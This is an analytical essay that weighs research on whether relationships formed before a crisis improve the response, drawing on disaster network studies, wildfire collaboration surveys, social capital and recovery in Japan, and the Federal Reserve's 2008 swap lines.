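Formal arrangements also connected organizations from different clusters. The American Red Cross was by far the most important go-between, and the National Response Plan had given it the job of linking charities, medical providers and federal agencies. The Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement under which US states send one another help, ranked second. A mandate or an agreement had put these organizations in the middle, though friendships may also have contributed to the links.

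However, the map has a large gap because the 187 reports came from 21 organizations, none of them a Louisiana agency. Most organizations on the map appear in only one source's reports. Some that seem to have worked alone may have had partners that nobody recorded, especially in the parishes where the damage was worst.

### Why comparing New York with the Gulf Coast proves little

The network data from 9/11 and Katrina don't show whether the two responses earned different reputations because New York's agencies already knew each other and the Gulf Coast's did not. Tierney and colleagues' figures work out at about 18 ties per organization in New York, against 1.1 in the Katrina data, but neither figure measures ties that existed before the disaster. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because Tierney's team drew on news accounts and interviews as well as situation reports, while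 Butts and colleagues used situation reports alone, mostly from outside the disaster area.

The disasters also differed in ways that would have affected the response however well the responders knew one another. The attacks in New York destroyed a small part of one city. Katrina had hurricane-force winds up to 190 kilometers from its center and a storm surge of more than eight meters in some places, and it displaced over 270,000 people. In New York, staff could set up a new operations center elsewhere in a city that still mostly functioned. In St. Bernard Parish, Louisiana, telephone service was out for several weeks and mobile service for several days. City, state and federal officials also disagreed about who was in charge of the response to Katrina, and a phone call between officials on good terms could not have settled that, even with working phones.

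Forecasters had warned of Katrina for days, however, which should have made the response easier to coordinate than the response to a surprise attack. With only two disasters and so many differences between them, no one can work out how much of the gap between the two responses was due to earlier ties.

The phone outage does suggest that relationships help in an emergency only if people can reach each other. Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey, in *Relational Risk Assessment and Management*, surveyed US Forest Service districts in four northwestern states before the 2013 fire season. Most districts reported having significant networks to draw on during a fire, but nearly half had no plan for staying in touch with other agencies if power and phones failed.

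### Old and new ties in two large fires

Wildfires are better suited to this research than terrorist attacks or hurricanes because they recur in known places and the responders are few enough to survey by name. Örjan Bodin, Daniel Nohrstedt and their colleagues studied the 2014 fire in Västmanland, Sweden, and the 2016 fire at Fort McMurray in Alberta, Canada. The Canadian fire, the larger of the two, forced 88,000 people to evacuate and destroyed 2,400 buildings, according to the researchers' article in The Conversation.

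The researchers surveyed people who had run the response from Alberta's provincial operations center and from an improvised headquarters in Sweden. Each person went through a list of the others and marked whom they had worked with before the fire and during it. These are the averages per person:

| | Västmanland, 2014 | Fort McMurray, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ties from before the fire | 6.9 | 13.7 |
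| Ties in use during the fire | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Share of ties in use that were new | 46% | 18% |
| Share of earlier ties that went unused | 46% | 43% |

Most working ties predated the fire in both places, 54 percent in Sweden and 82 percent in Canada. The share was higher in Canada because the Canadians had twice as many ties before the fire. Both groups used a similar proportion of their earlier ties, 57 percent in Canada and 54 percent in Sweden.

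To tell whether people favored old contacts, we also need to know how often they worked with strangers. The Swedes formed about 3.2 new ties each. If they had been as willing to work with a stranger as with an old contact, each person's list would have had only about 13 names, about six of them strangers. The same calculation for Canada gives a list of about 17. Faas and colleagues note that Bodin and Nohrstedt sent an earlier survey about the Swedish fire to 129 people, so the real lists were almost certainly longer. People in both countries therefore probably did favor those they already knew, as the use claim predicts.

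Their jobs, rather than their earlier acquaintance, may explain why these people worked together during the fire. Two people who both arrange evacuations for a living are likely to have met, but they would need each other in a fire even if they hadn't. The researchers also counted any earlier collaboration, however slight, as an old tie, but counted a tie during the fire only if the two people worked together a lot. Some people with "old" ties may therefore have barely known each other before the fire.

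Responders were more likely to revive an old tie if they had a colleague in common. This fits the theory that people are safer partners when their contacts know each other, though a shared colleague may just mean that all three had overlapping jobs. Responders tended to form new ties with people who already had many partners or held a formal leadership post. Those who didn't know anyone could look for the person in charge, so clear job titles partly made up for a lack of acquaintances.

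During the Swedish fire, people also hardly used some of the ties they had built in advance. Municipalities, agencies and associations in the county had a forum for emergency cooperation that met four times a year. One local official recalled that the group never came together during the fire, and that people found themselves among strangers from other parts of the county. The members were unsure what role the forum was supposed to play in an emergency. A short description of that role in a plan might have helped them more than an additional meeting each year.

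Canadian responders rated their cooperation more highly than Swedish responders did on all four questions: making contact, agreeing on goals and procedures, sharing information and coordinating work. These ratings are the survey's closest evidence on the speed claim, but they measure how well responders thought they had done, not how long they took. Alberta also had a permanent operations center and a single chain of command, whereas the Swedes set up their headquarters a few days into the fire. Either of these differences could explain the higher ratings.

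The Swedes' answers on making contact are harder to reconcile with the speed claim. They had half as many earlier ties as the Canadians, and almost half of the ties they used were new, yet on average they rated making contact as better than "well". So having fewer earlier ties did not stop them from finding partners, though they may have spent more time looking.

### Sharing a task mattered more than having many ties

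*Choose your collaborators wisely* (2022) examined whether ties helped responders to the same two fires do their jobs. It recorded who worked with whom, which tasks each responder worked on, and which tasks depended on one another. Responders were more effective when they collaborated with others on the same task, or when one person handled two tasks that depended on each other. Having more ties did not make a responder more effective.

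Evacuation and logistics, for example, are linked tasks. The people planning evacuation routes need to know where the shelters are, and the people supplying the shelters need to know how many evacuees are coming. If one planner handles both tasks, or the planners for each talk regularly, buses are less likely to arrive at a shelter with no beds. An evacuation planner with a dozen friends in public relations and forestry has more ties but still doesn't know where the beds are, and may lose time answering their calls.

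Earlier ties played a part in these results. Where people lacked earlier working relationships or recent disaster experience, or where the chain of command was unclear, effectiveness rose only if several people collaborated across several linked tasks. Simpler arrangements were enough where conditions were better. This suggests that people who know their partners can manage with less elaborate coordination than strangers need. But two fires aren't enough to separate the effect of earlier relationships from that of experience or clear command.

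*Choose your collaborators wisely* is the only one of the wildfire studies to test whether a person's ties are associated with better results, so it comes closest to testing whether relationships improve outcomes. But it measures success by responders' ratings of their own effectiveness, not by homes saved or hours lost. A person whose task happened to go smoothly may credit both themselves and their collaborators.

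Nowell and colleagues' surveys after 21 US fires show how much such ratings can depend on who gives them. Incident management teams, the specialist crews sent in to run the response to a large fire, rated the whole network's performance higher than local agencies did. People who thought one part of the response had gone badly also tended to rate the rest lower. Nowell and colleagues concluded that a single score for a whole network can mislead unless researchers say whose view it reflects.

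In The Conversation, the researchers who studied the two fires advise emergency managers to build relationships in calm times among people who will work on the same or connected tasks. They also warn that more collaboration is not always better. Their survey results are stronger evidence for building relationships among these people than for doing so in calm times, because the researchers did not compare old and new ties between people who shared a task.

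### Strangers in similar jobs

Knowing a partner beforehand may still make the work go more smoothly. In *Communication under Fire*, Nowell and Steelman (2015) studied three large US wildfires that threatened communities. They compared how well pairs of responders had known each other before the fire with how often they communicated during it and how many problems they had. They also recorded whether each pair belonged to the same kind of organization or had similar roles.

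Responders who had known each other better communicated more often and reported fewer problems. Familiarity was a better predictor of how often two people communicated than similar roles or affiliations were. People who knew each other and also had similar roles or affiliations reported the fewest problems.

Strangers with similar roles or affiliations had the most problems with each other, even more than strangers with different roles. *Communication Under Fire* (2016), a summary for practitioners by the Northwest Fire Science Consortium, suggests that such people assume too much about each other. For example, two fire managers from different agencies might each assume that the other uses the same radio procedure, whereas a fire manager would explain it to an electricity company. If that is right, agencies should start by introducing people to their counterparts.

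These results support the use claim, since people communicated most with those they knew. They also support one step in the argument for the speed claim, because misunderstandings take time to sort out. But Nowell and Steelman did not measure speed. They also relied on responders' own reports of problems, and people may be more forgiving of a friend's confusing message than of a stranger's. Responders may also have become friends because they found each other easy to work with.

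### Expected and actual brokers in 21 fires

*Patterns of preference and practice*, a study by Faas, Velez and colleagues of 21 fires in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington, avoids part of the memory problem because the researchers asked their first questions before the fires. In the winter of 2012–13, they asked local leaders to imagine that an incident management team had arrived from outside the area, and to name up to three people they would trust to explain the community to the team. After the fires of summer 2013, local responders named the people who had actually helped them work with the team, and those who had taken the lead in keeping agencies coordinated.

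The leaders mostly expected to rely on people from local agencies. The fire service received 40 percent of their nominations, and federal land agencies such as the Forest Service received 13 percent. After the fires, the fire service received less than 10 percent of the nominations for helping responders work with the team, while federal land agencies received 34 percent. Another 34 percent went to members of the team itself, meaning that many responders had dealt with the outsiders directly, without a broker.

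People also became much less likely to choose someone from their own type of agency. Before the fires, 45 percent had done so. Afterward, the figure was 3 percent for help in working with the team and 7 percent for coordination among agencies.

Part of this change comes from how the researchers collected the answers. Few people answered both surveys, so the percentages mostly compare different respondents. Municipal governments, which often nominated their own people, made 28 percent of the nominations before the fires but less than 3 percent of those about working with the team. Both surveys mentioned the local Forest Service, but the first also invited people to name anyone in their community whom they would trust, while the second asked who in the Forest Service or "other host and co-operator agencies" had helped or taken the lead. The answers are therefore not strictly comparable. Even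 so, the fire service still made about a third of the later nominations about working with the team, and its own members were no longer named most often.

Nowell and colleagues read the results as a missed opportunity, because the people whom communities trusted often did not become brokers. But fire chiefs may have been too busy fighting the fire to be brokers. Forest rangers may have been better placed, since the fires often started on land they managed and the Forest Service was usually there first. The study doesn't compare fires in which trusted people were brokers with fires in which they were not, so it can't show that they should have had the role. It bears on the use claim, not on speed or outcomes.

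It doesn't refute the use claim either. A county commissioner who named the fire chief as the person they trusted most might also have known the local ranger for years. During the fire, the commissioner could have used that old tie instead of the one they expected to use. Faas and colleagues recommend drills that bring together a wider range of agencies before the fire season. On their evidence, officials should invite people whose jobs will put them in the middle of the response, as well as those everyone already trusts.

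## Population studies of social capital and disaster recovery

Most of the wildfire surveys asked responders how well they thought they had done. Researchers who study whole populations can count how many people died or returned, which is a better test of whether ties improve outcomes. Aldrich, who has done much of this work, says in *Social capital and community resilience* that he compared 225 neighborhoods and villages hit by four disasters and found that measures of social capital predicted recovery better than wealth, damage or aid did. How strongly this supports forming ties before a crisis depends on how and when he measured social capital.

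### Tokyo after 1923 and Kobe after 1995

The 1923 earthquake and the fires that followed killed more than 140,000 people and leveled about 40 percent of Tokyo. Some neighborhoods then regained their population while others lost people. In *Social, not physical, infrastructure* (2012), Aldrich compared 39 neighborhoods to find out why. He drew on the records of neighborhood police officers, who had noted details such as pawnshop loans and the number of trucks. He used voter turnout in city elections and the number of political demonstrations each year as signs that residents could act together (*Social Capital in Post Disaster Recovery*, 2012).

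To separate social capital from wealth and damage, Aldrich matched neighborhoods that were similar in both but differed in how often residents demonstrated. Population return was 2 percent higher in neighborhoods with more demonstrations than average, or about 1,000 residents in a neighborhood of 50,000. In a second model, which followed the neighborhoods over time, higher turnout was associated with much faster population growth.

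However, the turnout figures come from elections held after the earthquake. Aldrich notes that all men had just gained the vote when these elections took place, and Japan passed that reform in 1925. People who had already resettled had more reason to vote than people still living in shacks elsewhere, so recovery may have raised turnout rather than the other way round.

The housing market is another possible explanation. Ogasawara (2026) found in *Urban Reconstruction and Population Redistribution* that rebuilding left less land for housing in the burned part of Tokyo and that rents rose. In 1935, the area still had fewer households than before the earthquake, but roughly as many people. Residents had let rooms to lodgers, and more servants and employees were living with their employers. A neighborhood's population could therefore recover even if its old residents did not return. Ogasawara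 did not test social capital, so this doesn't refute Aldrich, but the controls Aldrich lists don't include rents or the loss of housing land.

Kobe's population fell by about 95,000 in the year of the 1995 earthquake and did not return to its earlier level until 2004 (Shimada, *A Quantitative Study of Social Capital in the Tertiary Sector of Kobe*). In *The power of people*, Aldrich (2011) compared population recovery across the city's nine wards and found that social capital was the strongest and most robust predictor, ahead of damage, population density, economic conditions and inequality.

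Nine wards are very few for testing six explanations, even with data for many years. Aldrich also favored a fixed-effects model, which compares each ward with itself at other times. This removes lasting differences between wards, such as those in location and social capital, so the model can't be used to tell whether a ward benefited from having always been close-knit. The result is therefore better evidence about wards whose civic life was changing than about the ties wards had when the earthquake struck.

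### Deaths in the 2011 tsunami

Deaths in a tsunami are a stricter test of earlier ties, because the wave arrives too soon for people to form new ones. More than 21,000 people died in the earthquake and tsunami that struck northeastern Japan in March 2011, but the share of residents killed ranged from zero to 10 percent between municipalities. *The physical and social determinants of mortality in the 3.11 tsunami* (Aldrich and Sawada, 2015) used data on 133 municipalities and linked death rates to the height of the wave, social capital (with crime rates as a proxy), and support for the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed Japan for most of the postwar period. Aldrich told Heinberg that the height of the seawalls made little or no difference.

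An average for a whole town can't show whether the people who died were the ones with few ties, so Ye and Aldrich (2019) repeated the analysis by neighborhood. They found that social capital was associated with lower mortality only among people over 65. In neighborhoods with wealthier and better-educated residents, more cohesion was not associated with fewer deaths. The age difference makes sense if ties save people mainly by bringing someone to help them, since older people are more likely to need help getting uphill. But ties then made no visible difference for people who could look after themselves.

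Aldrich's *How social infrastructure saves lives*, a later study of more than 550 neighborhoods, found fewer deaths among the most vulnerable residents where there were more community centers, libraries and parks. Aldrich values these places because people form relationships there, but some of them may also have saved lives by giving people somewhere to run to.

### What the proxies may really measure

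Each of Aldrich's proxies could pick up something other than ties:

| Proxy | Where Aldrich used it | What else it may capture |
|---|---|---|
| Voter turnout | Tokyo | How many residents had already resettled |
| Political demonstrations | Tokyo | Labor disputes, or anger about the rebuilding |
| Nonprofit organizations | Kobe | Schools and clinics, which make a ward easier to live in |
| Low crime | 2011 tsunami | Jobs, schooling and policing |
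| Support for the ruling party | 2011 tsunami | Public spending in loyal districts |

Disasters can also change the proxies for social capital. *Natural disasters and indicators of social cohesion*, a study of Chile, found that people in areas more exposed to earthquakes voted, volunteered and gave to charity more, and committed less crime. The differences faded with time. If the same happened in Japan, a researcher who measured civic life soon after an earthquake would partly be measuring the earthquake's effects. In Kobe, 1.2 million volunteers came to help, and some of the groups they worked with may not have existed before the earthquake.

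Crime rates have a different weakness because they may reflect schooling and unemployment as well as social ties. *Destruction from Above* (Harada, Ito and Smith) found that the Tokyo neighborhoods damaged most by bombing in the Second World War had more crime decades later, but also less schooling and more unemployment. Experiments with residents also found less altruism in these neighborhoods, so crime there was still some sign of weak ties.

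### Iwanuma: asking people before the tsunami

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking people about their ties before a disaster, as happened by chance in Iwanuma, Japan. In August 2010, researchers running a national study of aging mailed a questionnaire to all 8,576 of the city's residents aged 65 or over, and 59 percent replied. Seven months later, the tsunami flooded 48 percent of the city's land, killed 180 residents and damaged 5,542 houses. The researchers surveyed the survivors again in October 2013.

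Hikichi, Tsuboya and colleagues (2017), in *Social capital and cognitive decline in the aftermath of a natural disaster*, used the answers of 3,566 people who took part in both surveys. They distinguished what people felt about their community (trust, mutual help and attachment) from what they did, such as how often they saw friends and went to sports or hobby clubs. Trained assessors had visited people at home and graded their cognitive disability on an eight-level scale for the national care insurance system, so the outcome did not depend on anyone's memory of the disaster.

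The share of people with some cognitive impairment rose from 4 to 11 percent, though they were also three years older by then. Each step on a five-step scale of housing damage was associated with an extra 0.05 levels of impairment. A destroyed house was therefore associated with about 0.2 more levels of impairment than an undamaged one, nearly as much as the 0.23 associated with having a stroke.

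People who socialized more after the tsunami than before it showed less of this decline. In the researchers' model, a one-point rise in the socializing score offset 0.07 levels per step of housing damage, and without that rise each step added 0.04 levels. Feelings of trust and attachment didn't noticeably weaken the effect of housing damage. This is a reason for anyone planning to build relationships to care more about whether people keep meeting than about how much trust and attachment they express.

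But the model compares changes in socializing with changes in cognition, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the ties people had before the tsunami, even though the researchers had measured them. People who had socialized little in 2010 were better protected if they became more active afterward, and housing damage did more harm to people who had been active if they then withdrew. Hikichi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out reverse causation, since people whose memory is failing may stop going to their clubs.

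Other papers on Iwanuma use the 2010 answers more directly. *Pre-disaster social support is protective for onset of post-disaster depression* (Sasaki, Aida and colleagues, 2019) reported that people who had social support before the tsunami were less likely to become depressed after it. In *Can Community Social Cohesion Prevent Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Hikichi, Aida and colleagues tested whether people from communities that were more cohesive in 2010 had a lower risk of the disorder, and their later paper describes social capital as protective. The ties in these studies clearly existed before the disaster, but people with more support may also have been more outgoing or healthier to begin with, which could protect them too.

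People who lose their homes can also lose their social ties. *Disaster-related home loss, mental health, and risk of cognitive disability* (2025) estimated that depressive symptoms accounted for 48 percent of the effect of home loss on cognitive disability in Iwanuma, and loss of community cohesion for 19 percent, though the estimate for cohesion was only marginally significant. How officials rehouse people may affect whether they lose these ties. Hikichi and colleagues cite a survey of 281 survivors in temporary housing, in which those who had moved there with their community reported more support from neighbors than those whom officials had placed individually by lottery.

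### Who got help in Tamil Nadu, and other mixed results

Before the 2004 tsunami, the fishing villages of Tamil Nadu had strong ties organized around hamlet and parish councils. Aldrich (2011), in *The Externalities of Strong Social Capital*, found that the councils sped up their members' recovery and connected them to aid organizations. But they also made recovery harder for Dalits (who are at the bottom of the caste system), women, Muslims and migrants.

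Ties beyond the village also mattered. Aldrich told Heinberg that survivors with links to charities and outside authorities got roughly twice as much aid as those who could rely only on the government. Some of these ties probably formed after the tsunami, since many aid organizations came to the coast because of it. Regular attendance at funerals and weddings, which people would have built up over years, also predicted how much aid a survivor could get. Attendance may reflect health and standing in the village as well as friendship.

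In Sri Lanka, a survey of 187 households after the same tsunami found that links to charities helped people secure food, water and shelter, while close family ties were sometimes associated with a worse view of the recovery. *Social cohesion and quality of life among survivors of a natural disaster* followed people after a hurricane and found that cohesion was associated with better psychological and social quality of life at 15 months but not at 6, and had no link to physical quality of life at either point. If the benefits of social ties take more than six months to appear, they are of little use to someone managing an emergency.

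Recent reviews don't resolve these differences. *Current evidence and future directions for social and societal resilience factors*, a November 2025 overview of systematic reviews, describes a large literature linking support from family and friends to better mental health, but calls research on wider factors, such as community cohesion and trust in institutions, "very sparse". *Social capital and community resilience in disaster contexts* (Duque Monsalve, Valencia Londoño and colleagues, 2026) notes broad agreement that social capital matters, but says researchers still need to work out which kinds help at which stage of a disaster.

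### Neighbors over months, leaders over hours

Aldrich suggests three ways ties help a neighborhood recover. People with ties to a place are more likely to return and speak up for it, can act together more easily, and help one another while shops and government offices are closed. The first matters most for population counts, because each household's decision to return depends on whether its neighbors are returning. In one part of New Orleans, over 90 percent of Vietnamese American residents were back by spring 2007, compared with fewer than half of African American residents. Leaders of the Vietnamese American church had driven to shelters in three states to find their parishioners.

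Residents deciding whether to move back to a ruined street can wait a year to see what others do, but officials in a fast-moving crisis, such as finance ministers, can't. A slow recovery also gives people time to make up for ties they lacked. In Kobe, the residents of Mikura had little history of working together but organized themselves after the earthquake.

The mechanism most likely to apply to an AI crisis is that people act on a warning from someone they know. Survivors of the 2011 tsunami told Aldrich and Sawada that many people had stayed put when the sirens sounded, and that those who left often did so because a neighbor or friend urged them to. This took minutes, as it might between two officials. But the researchers could interview only survivors, so they may have missed people who died because a trusted friend told them there was no danger. The neighbors and friends were also only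 asking people to walk uphill, while an official passing on a warning may be asking a rival to do something expensive.

The habit of acting together may also carry over from neighborhoods to officials. When fires broke out in Kobe and the hydrants lacked pressure, people in Mano, who had campaigned together for decades, formed a line and passed buckets of water, while residents of Mikura watched their homes burn. This is the best example in these studies of pre-existing ties speeding up a response, though it compares only two neighborhoods. Officials who know each other well might start work just as quickly, but only on tasks they already have the authority to do.

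## Interviews and statistics on central bank swap lines in 2008

Central bank governors can act faster than most officials because they can often commit billions of dollars without waiting for a parliament. At the peak of its lending in the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had more than $580 billion on loan to foreign central banks through swap lines, agreements in which two central banks exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange. Several of the governors had known each other for years, but they also had strong reasons to cooperate whether or not they were friends, so it is hard to tell what their friendships added.

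### How a swap line works

Suppose one euro is worth $1.25 and the European Central Bank (ECB) draws $1 billion. The Fed credits the ECB with $1 billion, and the ECB credits the Fed with €800 million. The ECB lends the dollars to banks in the euro area against collateral. Ninety days later, the banks repay the ECB, and the two central banks return the original sums, whatever the market exchange rate is by then. The ECB also pays interest, which at 2 percent a year comes to about $5 million.

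The Fed takes little risk, because the ECB bears the loss if a European bank fails to repay. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB refused to pay and the euro had fallen. At $1 per euro, for example, the €800 million would be worth $200 million less than the dollars the Fed had lent. *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018), an account by three former US officials, puts the risk at "essentially zero".

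European banks needed dollars because they had used short-term loans to buy American mortgages and other dollar assets. In the summer of 2007, lenders became reluctant to renew those loans. The ECB could create euros to help its banks, but not dollars. The euro area's central banks held only about $200 billion in foreign-currency reserves, and the ECB eventually borrowed more than $310 billion through its swap line.

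The shortage also caused trouble in the United States. European banks rushed to borrow in the overnight lending market when it opened in New York, which pushed up the interest rate that the Fed was trying to hold steady. The rate fell again after the European trading day ended. Foreign banks also sold mortgages to raise cash, which put more pressure on American markets. The Fed therefore had domestic reasons to help Europe, apart from any friendship between central bankers.

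### The argument that trust mattered

Aditi Sahasrabuddhe's *This Time It's Personal* (2022) argues that trust between central bank governors shaped who got a swap line. On her account, governors whom the Fed's leaders trusted could get dollars with a phone call. Others had to spend their own reserves or borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which usually attaches conditions. She developed the argument in *This Time Is Different?* (2025), a chapter of her book *Bankers' Trust*.

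For the 2022 paper, she interviewed 20 current and former officials between 2018 and 2020. Five of them had led central banks during the crisis: Ben Bernanke of the Fed, Mervyn King of the Bank of England, Jean-Claude Trichet of the ECB, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Duvvuri Subbarao of the Reserve Bank of India. She compared their accounts with one another and with transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, the group of Fed officials that sets US interest rates and approved the swap lines.

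Some of the central bankers had known each other for decades. In the 1980s, Bernanke and King had worked in the same suite of offices at MIT, and they met again over lunch not long after Bernanke became Fed chair. King had met Trichet at Cambridge University. Governors also met regularly in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, where those from advanced economies held invitation-only dinners. Several told Sahasrabuddhe that these dinners created strong personal ties, and Trichet called the group a "collective brain".

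But the dinners brought together people who ran the central banks of rich economies, and those economies also had most of the banks that were short of dollars. The type of economy could therefore explain both why a governor was invited to the dinners and why the central bank got a swap line.

The interviews took place at least ten years after the first swap lines, and Sahasrabuddhe asked directly how relationships had influenced the response. This may have led interviewees to emphasize relationships, although one former Fed official brought them up before she got to her questions. Sahasrabuddhe thinks former officials are more likely to play down their personal influence, given public criticism of secretive lending. But few of her interviewees came from countries that the Fed had turned down, and some people she approached in Mexico and Iceland declined or did not reply.

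Many interviewees also thought that another Fed chair might have responded differently, mostly because Bernanke's research on the Great Depression had taught him the danger of letting credit collapse. That is a reason to think his knowledge mattered, regardless of whom he knew abroad.

### Who got a line and who didn't

The transcript of the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008) and the account by Sheets and colleagues give the dates and terms of the fourteen lines:

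| Date | Central banks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | ECB, Switzerland | $20 billion and $4 billion at first; no cap from October 2008 |
| September 18, 2008 | Japan, England, Canada | No cap for Japan and England from October 2008; $30 billion for Canada |
| September 24, 2008 | Australia, Sweden, Norway, Denmark | Fixed limits, such as $30 billion for Australia |
| October 28, 2008 | New Zealand | $15 billion |
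| October 29, 2008 | Mexico, Brazil, Korea, Singapore | $30 billion each, with at most $5 billion per drawing |

Sahasrabuddhe's book describes the first ten lines as unconditional, but according to Sheets and colleagues, the Fed kept the right to approve each drawing even after it removed the caps. The four emerging economies faced stricter terms. They had to announce publicly when they drew on their lines, and the Fed could seize their assets at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York if they failed to repay.

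There is no complete public list of the countries that the Fed refused a swap line. Sahasrabuddhe's book lists Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. Her 2022 paper, which counts only countries that were short of dollars, lists Chile, Hungary, Iceland, India, Russia and Turkey. The Federal Reserve transcript does little to resolve the difference, because the Fed blacked out most of the names. Nathan Sheets, who then ran the Fed's international finance division, told the committee that Iceland had asked for a line and the staff had advised against it. He mentioned Chile, India and South Africa only as countries that might ask.

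A simple rule matches the Fed's decisions on 19 of the 21 applicants in the book's list: lend to every advanced economy that asks, and to an emerging economy only if it has a GDP of around $1 trillion or is a major financial center. The exceptions are Iceland, an advanced economy, and India, which had a GDP of over $1 trillion. The Fed refused both. Russia, which appears only in the paper, would be a third exception.

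The staff's reasons for choosing the four emerging economies included their size, financial importance and sound policies, and the likelihood that a swap line would help. But the staff may have chosen these criteria to suit countries they already favored. Sheets told the committee that "it just so happens" that Mexico, Brazil and Korea all had GDPs of around $1 trillion, which seemed a reasonable cutoff. Personal ties could have influenced the shortlist without anyone mentioning them at the meeting.

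### Mexico, India, Iceland and New Zealand

Mexico is Sahasrabuddhe's main example of trust affecting the Fed's decisions. Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of Mexico's central bank, asked Fed officials for a swap line in October 2008, after large Mexican companies had lost money on currency bets. He wanted it to reassure markets and promised to use Mexico's own reserves first. When Sahasrabuddhe asked Fed officials why some of them had wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of going to the IMF, one replied, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties." Officials told her that they had known and trusted Ortiz before the crisis.

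The Federal Reserve transcript offers less support for this view. Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, praised Mexico's "very good central bank governor", but also called the country a national security risk and pointed to its economic links with the United States. Sahasrabuddhe's book reports Fisher as saying that it would be "an insult" to deny the four emerging economies their lines, but in the transcript he was objecting to the idea of making them put up US Treasury securities as collateral. Bernanke also told the committee that the secretaries of the Treasury and of state agreed these were the right four countries, so the choice had support well beyond people who knew Ortiz.

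India looked similar to the four on paper, and US banks had more money at stake there than in Brazil. Some central bankers told Sahasrabuddhe that India's chances suffered because Subbarao and Bernanke were not close, though her 2022 paper notes that neither man expressed this view. Subbarao had become governor only in September 2008, so the two had had little time to get to know each other as fellow governors. Sheets gave the committee another reason for leaving India out, saying that its financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world.

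India got a dollar swap line from Japan instead, and Sahasrabuddhe credits the trust between Subbarao and Shirakawa. Since Subbarao was new as governor, much of that trust probably formed during the crisis or carried over from Shirakawa's good relationship with the previous Indian governor. The two countries also had strong economic relations, which might have been enough on their own to produce an agreement.

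Close contact can also give a lender good reasons to refuse to lend. European central bankers distrusted Davíð Oddsson, the former prime minister who ran Iceland's central bank, but much of this distrust came from how Iceland had behaved. Sweden's governor complained that Iceland had signed a deal requiring it to reform its banks and then "delivered nothing". An Icelandic official told Sahasrabuddhe that Trichet was furious to learn that Icelandic banks had quietly been funding themselves through the ECB.

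Iceland might have been refused a swap line even if its governor had been trusted. It wanted $1 billion to $2 billion, while its banks owed about $170 billion. Sheets told the committee that a line that small would do little to counter a loss of confidence in a banking system of that size.

Friendship and US bank exposure (the amount American banks had at stake in a country) explain New Zealand's line less well. US banks had less at stake there than in almost any other country that applied, and Sahasrabuddhe describes no friendship between its governor and the Fed's leaders. The committee approved $15 billion without discussion (her book gives $25 billion). Precedent is the most likely explanation, because the Fed had already opened lines with Australia, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and the staff proposed the same features for New Zealand.

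Sahasrabuddhe doesn't describe a friendship behind Korea's line either. Korea was the only one of the four emerging economies to use its line much, borrowing just over $16 billion at the peak. Mexico drew $3.2 billion once as a precaution, and Brazil and Singapore borrowed nothing.

### American banks and American interests

Three earlier studies, summarized in *Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe 2019), explain the Fed's choices mainly by American interests. Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha found that emerging economies were more likely to get a line if US banks had more at stake there. Lawrence Broz found the same in a larger sample that included advanced economies. McDowell examined the Fed's lending case by case and concluded that it was defensive. For example, if banks in Korea could not get dollars, they might default on loans from banks in New York. Trade with the United States did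 not predict which countries got a line.

Bank exposure may also explain Mexico's swap line better than Sahasrabuddhe allows. She wrote in a 2019 article that US banks were not heavily exposed to Mexico. But a chart in her later book appears to show that they were more exposed to Mexico than to any other applicant included except Japan. The chart leaves out Britain and the euro area. If it is right, the Fed had a strong reason to help Mexico regardless of who ran the Mexican central bank.

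The 2019 article gave personal ties only a small role. It argued that the Fed favored countries that let money move freely across their borders and, among emerging economies, those that had gained influence in global financial institutions and supported American leadership of those institutions. In a statistical model of 129 economies, a fully open economy had about a 20 percent chance of getting a swap line, compared with about 3 percent for economies in the bottom fifth of the openness scale.

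On that scale, from 0 to 1, India scored 0.16 and Brazil 0.65. In 2019, Sahasrabuddhe therefore attributed the Fed's refusal to give India a swap line to India's capital controls and its calls to reform global institutions. Her later work attributes the refusal largely to the lack of a close relationship. Both explanations are plausible, and one country's case isn't enough to tell which is right.

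The statistical studies, as she describes them, did not measure personal ties, so they can't rule out that ties mattered. The fullest model in the 2019 article accounted for 45 percent of the variation in who got a line. Friendship, among many other things, could account for some of the rest. A better test would compare governors who knew the Fed's leaders before August 2007 with governors who didn't, among applicants whose countries mattered equally to US banks.

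In a July 2026 review of Sahasrabuddhe's book *Bankers' Trust*, William Allen argues that she "consistently overstates her argument" by attributing too much to relationships and too little to events (Allen 2026). Allen also says she gets some history wrong, and doubts that the death in 1928 of Benjamin Strong, the head of the New York Fed, mattered as much to the 1930s as she claims.

Allen and Sahasrabuddhe disagree about why swap lines were safe. Sahasrabuddhe argues that the risks were large, and that the Fed reduced them by lending only to people it trusted. Allen says the financial risk has little to do with the personalities involved. The way a swap works favors Allen's view. In the earlier example, the Fed holds €800 million and a promise from the ECB, and it would still have both if the ECB's president changed. The Fed does still have to trust the ECB as an institution to repay.

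Allen also explains why governments relied on the Fed more than on the IMF. Net of repayments, the Fed lent $530 billion through swaps in 2008, while the IMF lent $18 billion. The IMF had no suitable way to lend so much so fast, and it needs approval from a board that represents its member countries. On this view, the Fed was faster because of how it makes decisions, and its leaders' friendships need not have mattered much.

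### How long the lines took to set up

If old friendships speed up agreement, friends should agree quickly each time a crisis comes. The dates show large differences:

| Crisis | Time to a swap line | People and agreements |
|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | 1–2 days (England) | King and the Fed's vice chair were close |
| Market stress from August 9, 2007 | 119 days (ECB) | Bernanke and Trichet knew each other |
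| Lehman Brothers' collapse, September 15, 2008 | 3 days (Japan, England, Canada) | Lines with the ECB and Switzerland already existed |
| COVID-19, March 2020 | None for five central banks | New leaders, but standing lines |

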